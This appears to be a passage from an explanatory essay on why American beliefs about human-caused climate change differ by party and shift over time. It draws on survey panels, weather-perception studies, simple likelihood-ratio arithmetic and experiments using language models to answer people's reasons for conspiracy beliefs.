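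The wording of the question matters a lot. In spring 2026, the share of Americans who blamed human activity for warming was 64% in Gallup's survey, 59% in the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), and 48% in a Pew Research Center survey described in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). Pew also counts people who think there is no solid evidence of warming and people who aren't sure. By Pew's measure, 20% of Republicans blamed human activity in 2016 and 21% did in 2026, so the sharp fall in Gallup's figures since 2016 may partly reflect an unusually high reading that year. Neither series shows Republicans moving towards the scientists' view.

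Another 37% of Republicans in Pew's 2026 survey said the Earth is warming because of natural patterns. Together with the 21%, most Republicans accept the warming. More hot years cannot change these people's minds about the cause, because both explanations predict hot years. Temperatures at different heights can distinguish the two explanations, because greenhouse gases should cool the upper atmosphere while they warm the lower one, and a brighter sun should warm both. Satellites and balloons have recorded the first pattern, but nearly everyone has to rely on scientists for that evidence.

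Republicans with a postgraduate degree are no more likely to blame human activity for warming than those who never went to college. About 20% of each group do. But those with a postgraduate degree are more likely to blame natural patterns (48% compared with 29%) and much less likely to say they aren't sure.

### Changed minds and changed parties

The group of people who call themselves Republicans has changed since 1997. Suppose two parties have 100 members each, and half of each party believes in human-caused warming. If 20 believers leave the first party for the second and 20 doubters go the other way, belief falls to 30% in the first and rises to 70% in the second, though nobody has changed their mind about the climate. Researchers have to question the same people again to tell party switching apart from a change of belief.

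The Voter Study Group's *Degrees of Change* (2020) compares the answers that 3,693 Americans gave in 2011 and 2019. On whether warming is happening, 24% had changed their answer (including moves into or out of "not sure"), with equal numbers going each way. The share was 41% among Republicans and 12% among Democrats. On the cause of warming, 23% of Republicans moved towards natural causes and 17% towards human activity. Among Democrats, 7% moved towards natural causes and 15% towards human activity. Changes of mind therefore seem to account for at least some of the divergence between the parties.

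Researchers surveyed the same Oklahoma households every season for four years. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Study reveals wavering in conservative climate beliefs*, 41% of conservatives switched between rejecting and accepting human-caused climate change at some point, often switching back, compared with 19% of liberal Democrats. Some of this switching must come from careless answers, because someone who accidentally gives the wrong answer 2% of the time has more than a one in four chance of doing so at least once in 16 surveys.

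Jenkins-Smith, Ripberger and colleagues, who ran the panel, report in *Living the recurring dream* that they used measures of attention and response time to allow for such errors. They found that beliefs were less stable among Republicans and conservatives who knew that most climate scientists accept climate change, and among those who followed the issue most closely. This instability means that their minds were not closed. Their beliefs may have shifted because they kept hearing one thing from scientists and another from their own party.

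Age also divides Republicans. In Pew's survey, 39% of those under 30 blamed human activity, compared with 8% of those 65 and over. If young newcomers replaced 1.5% of Republicans each year, and were 31 points more likely to blame human activity than those they replaced, the share of the party blaming it would rise by about half a point a year, or five points in a decade. Pew's figure for the party hasn't risen, possibly because the age gap is too recent to have affected it. *Are younger Republicans warming up to climate change?*, from the National Center for Science Education, describes a University of Chicago poll in which 26% of both younger and older Republicans blamed humans in 2017. By 2025, the figures were 42% for those under 45 and 29% for the rest.

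Such a gap can open when existing voters change their minds. The Voter Study Group estimated from its panel that a Republican who was 20 in 2011 had a 30% chance of moving towards the view that humans cause warming by 2019, and a 19% chance of moving away from it. For a 70-year-old, the chances were 10% and 24%. But young Republicans were more likely to start doubting that warming is happening than to start believing it, perhaps because they were learning their party's position. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) notes that most changes in American opinion happen as younger generations replace older ones. These panels suggest that replacement only partly explains changes in opinion on climate change.

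In New Zealand, agreement that climate change is real and that humans cause it rose in nearly every generation between 2009 and 2018. *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase* (Milfont, Zubielevitch and colleagues, 2021) draws on answers from 56,513 people over that period. Older people started from a lower level, but their agreement grew about as fast as that of younger people, so age doesn't prevent people from learning about the climate. The study did not compare supporters of different parties, so it doesn't show whether New Zealand did better because its politics were less divided on the issue.

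### What one person can learn from the weather

Decades of warming are overwhelming evidence to a scientist with records from the whole planet, but much weaker evidence to someone who has experienced only the weather in one place, because local weather varies so much from year to year.

Suppose that summers in a woman's town are warming by half a degree Fahrenheit per decade, with random variation around this trend that has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. She compares this trend with the hypothesis that nothing is changing. If the trend makes a summer d degrees warmer than her idea of normal, that summer adds d²/(2 × 2²) on average to the log likelihood ratio. After ten years d is only half a degree, so she learns almost nothing from the early summers.

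This assumes she remembers what summers were like at the start, which most people probably don't. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, 2019) measured how often Americans remarked on the weather in more than 2 billion social media posts. People commented on unusual temperatures less and less as the same temperatures recurred. Moore and colleagues estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on what they experienced between two and eight years earlier.

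If the woman compares each summer with those of about five years before, d never grows beyond a quarter of a degree. The typical likelihood ratios in favor of warming are then:

| Summers | If she remembers the original climate | If she compares with five years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

A person who judges each summer against recent ones has almost no evidence of warming after forty summers, though a perfect memory would have given her good evidence after thirty. This can happen even if she has no wish to deny warming and judges each summer's temperature accurately, because she no longer remembers the earlier summers she would need for comparison. Using climate models, Moore and colleagues found that temperatures measured against such a shifting baseline would remain hard to distinguish from normal throughout this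 century.

The posts stayed just as gloomy in extreme temperatures, so people had stopped mentioning the weather without getting used to it. This is also a reason for some caution about the estimate. People may stop posting about a third hot summer because it is no longer news to their friends, even though they still remember that summers used to be cooler.

### Belief and the memory of weather

People notice when a season is unusual. Ripberger, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian versus politically motivated reasoning in human perception of climate anomalies*, compared what 1,760 people in the Oklahoma panel said about 11 consecutive seasons with readings from 120 weather stations. Participants said whether each season had been cooler than previous ones (scored 1), about the same (2) or warmer (3). Each extra degree Fahrenheit raised the average answer by 0.22, so a season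 five degrees warmer than normal raised it by about one point. The effect was weaker when temperatures varied more from day to day, as we would expect if people give noisy evidence less weight.

Politics made a small difference. Liberal Democrats' answers were about 0.1 points warmer than average and conservative Republicans' about 0.1 cooler, though both groups had nearly the same weather. Ripberger and colleagues call this bias subtle, and it is small compared with the effect of a hot season. But the 0.2-point gap between the groups is equivalent to nearly a full degree of warming, more than the woman's town would see in ten years. People can therefore report the weather quite accurately from season to season and still disagree about whether the climate has changed.

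This looks like mild biased assimilation, and it may happen without a motive. Someone who believes the planet is heating up but has forgotten how warm last spring was can reasonably guess that it was warm. Her mistake would be to later treat that guess as an observation.

In 2013, Peter Howe and Anthony Leiserowitz reported a similar effect in a national survey. People's memories of the previous summer and winter were related to the recorded weather, but people who thought global warming was not happening were less likely to remember a warmer-than-normal summer, even after the researchers allowed for local conditions. In another 2013 study, Teresa Myers and colleagues surveyed one group of Americans in both 2008 and 2011 to see whether belief in global warming or the perceived experience of it came first. They found effects in both directions. People who thought they had experienced global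 warming became surer that it was happening, mainly if they were not very engaged with the issue. People who were already sure became more likely to think they had experienced it, and this happened mainly among the very engaged. The second effect is roughly what a strong prior should produce when evidence is ambiguous, though Myers and colleagues called it motivated reasoning.

Other results show people giving the weather too much weight. In experiments that Ye Li, Eric Johnson and Lisa Zaval published in 2011, Americans and Australians who thought the day was warmer than usual believed more strongly in global warming and gave more to a charity that fights it. One warm day has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, so they were clearly overreacting to a weak signal. Cold days have the opposite effect, so this overreaction makes beliefs fluctuate without lastingly correcting them. Gallup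 found that the share of Americans who worry a great deal about warming rose by at least five points in each of three years with unusually warm winters. But *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* detected no lasting change in New Hampshire after Hurricane Sandy brushed the state in 2012.

People's reports of extreme weather are even less reliable. The University of Michigan's *Perception of extreme weather processed through partisan lens* describes a survey in which 41% of people said they had experienced a drought in the past five years, but only 4% lived in a county with a recorded one. Some of them may use the word "drought" more loosely than the people who keep the records. In Pew's survey, 85% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said extreme weather had become more common, a gap of 36 points. The gap between the highest and lowest regions of the country was 9 points.

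Doubters rely on experience as well. The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment* (2025) asked the 13% of its American respondents who saw no solid evidence of warming for their main reason. The most common answer, given by 35%, was personal observation. Only about 90 people answered, but their reason is plausible for someone who judges normal weather by the past five years.

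### Years of hearing from one's party

Between 2008 and 2010, the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell from 42% to 29%, a drop that nothing in the weather could have justified. Dunlap and colleagues connect the rise in skepticism with the reaction to Barack Obama's election, when conservative groups campaigned against climate legislation and doubt became normal among Republican politicians. Belief among Democrats also fell, by 6 points, so the recession and other events probably played some part.

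Palm, Lewis and Feng (2017), in *What Causes People to Change Their Opinion About Climate Change?*, studied a large panel of Americans surveyed in 2010 and again in 2014. Hot summers, warm winters, droughts and natural disasters had minimal effect on whether people changed their opinion. Ideology and party mattered much more, as did how people ranked protecting the environment against economic growth. Party had a stronger effect on people who followed the news closely.

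Palm and colleagues see this last result as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people bring their opinions into line with those of others in their party. Attentive partisans know their party's position better, so they have more chance to adopt it. But the credibility account predicts the same pattern, because people who follow more news hear more from the sources they trust. It also predicted this pattern for people who know more science.

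The comments people hear can add up quickly. Suppose a woman hears a commentator she trusts dismiss climate change once a week, and gives each comment a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. After four years, the comments have multiplied her odds against climate change by about 60, which outweighs the 19 to 1 in its favor from thirty perfectly remembered summers. This calculation treats the comments as independent, but they usually aren't, because commentators repeat one another. Someone trying to be accurate should give the two-hundredth version of a talking point almost no weight. The credibility account can therefore explain Palm's result without a motive, but to explain large changes it may have to assume that people mistakenly count the same evidence many times.

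In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who thought the news generally exaggerated global warming rose from 34% in 1997 to 59% in 2008, and was 71% in 2026. Dunlap reported that the share who said most scientists believe warming is occurring also rose, from 39% in 1997 to 56% in both 2001 and 2008. So more Republicans knew what scientists thought, but between 2003 and 2008 they became less likely to blame human activity for warming. Falling trust in the news could have caused that change, or Republicans could have come to distrust the news because it kept reporting something they didn't want to hear. A panel survey asking about trust before each change in the party's message could help show which came first.

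### How long persuasion lasts

What people hear later can weaken the effect of a message that works. Most fact-checks in the experiment described earlier lost much of their effect within two weeks unless people received reminders. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found a similar problem with climate messages in a 2022 study. They had Americans read real news articles about climate science and then questioned them repeatedly. The articles made people's beliefs more accurate at first, but the gains soon faded, and reading skeptics' opinion pieces also eroded them.

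Consensus messages may do a little better at changing people's estimates of scientific agreement. In 2020, Rakoen Maertens, Frederik Anseel and Sander van der Linden found that such a message still affected these estimates a week later. A week is short, though, and estimates of agreement change more easily than beliefs about the climate. Ranney and Clark, who study how people learn about warming, hold that teaching the science itself changes views in the medium to long run, whatever people's culture.

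Forgetting would explain some of this decay. A person who remembers the conclusion of a fact-check but not the reasons for it has little to say when a friend repeats the myth. Distrust could also contribute, if people accept a claim while reading it and later remember that they distrust the source. Both can happen without any motive to reject the correction, but such a motive would speed them up.

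### Answering a skeptic's own reasons

Most messages are the same for everyone, so they rarely address a person's reasons for a belief. For example, telling a skeptic that 97% of scientists disagree with him does not address his belief that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than cars. Since 2024, researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots, to respond to each person's reasons at a scale that human experts could not manage.

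Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported the best-known of these experiments in 2024, with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory:

1. Each participant described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence for it and rated their confidence in it.
2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, answered that evidence over three rounds of written conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with it.
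3. Participants rated their confidence again, then and in later follow-ups.

Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not shrunk two months later. Confidence fell even among people who said the theory was important to how they saw themselves.

Suppose a man is 80% confident in a theory. A fall of one fifth takes him to 64%, so his odds drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. The conversation has had the effect of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.25, slightly less than that of a single chip in Edwards's experiment. That is a small change for several paragraphs of specific evidence, and he still thinks the theory is probably true. But his confidence has moved in the right direction and stayed there, which would not happen if he were closed to evidence.

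Later experiments tested why it worked. When Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions, the effect depended on the model using facts and evidence. In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a model, and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups. This suggests that people responded more to the arguments than to who they thought was making them, although they may have trusted both sources about equally.

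The evidence on climate change is less impressive. In a 2024 study by Kaiping Chen and colleagues, more than 3,000 people talked to GPT-3, an older model, about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The people least convinced about climate change disliked the conversation more than others did, but their views moved towards the scientific position by about 6% of the scale. The study measured views only immediately before and after the conversation, so it could not show whether the change lasted.

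Bad arguments can change beliefs too. In three experiments that Costello and colleagues released in January 2026, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people. Participants had apparently treated detailed claims as evidence and could not easily tell which were false.

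Strong views also soften outside experiments. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* followed people in the United States and the Netherlands, including about 13,000 Dutch people for up to 13 years. Some of the apparent moderation is measurement error, since a person who ticks the most extreme box by accident will probably tick a milder one next time. The many waves of the Dutch survey reduce that problem.

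Strong beliefs are therefore not always closed to evidence. Believers in conspiracy theories shifted their views when someone answered their reasons, and Republicans in Oklahoma changed their minds about the climate more often than Democrats did. These changes don't settle whether motives matter, because Kunda's theory also predicts that people will back away from a conclusion they want once they can no longer justify it. Two months is also a short follow-up for someone who will keep hearing the opposite from their party every week for years.
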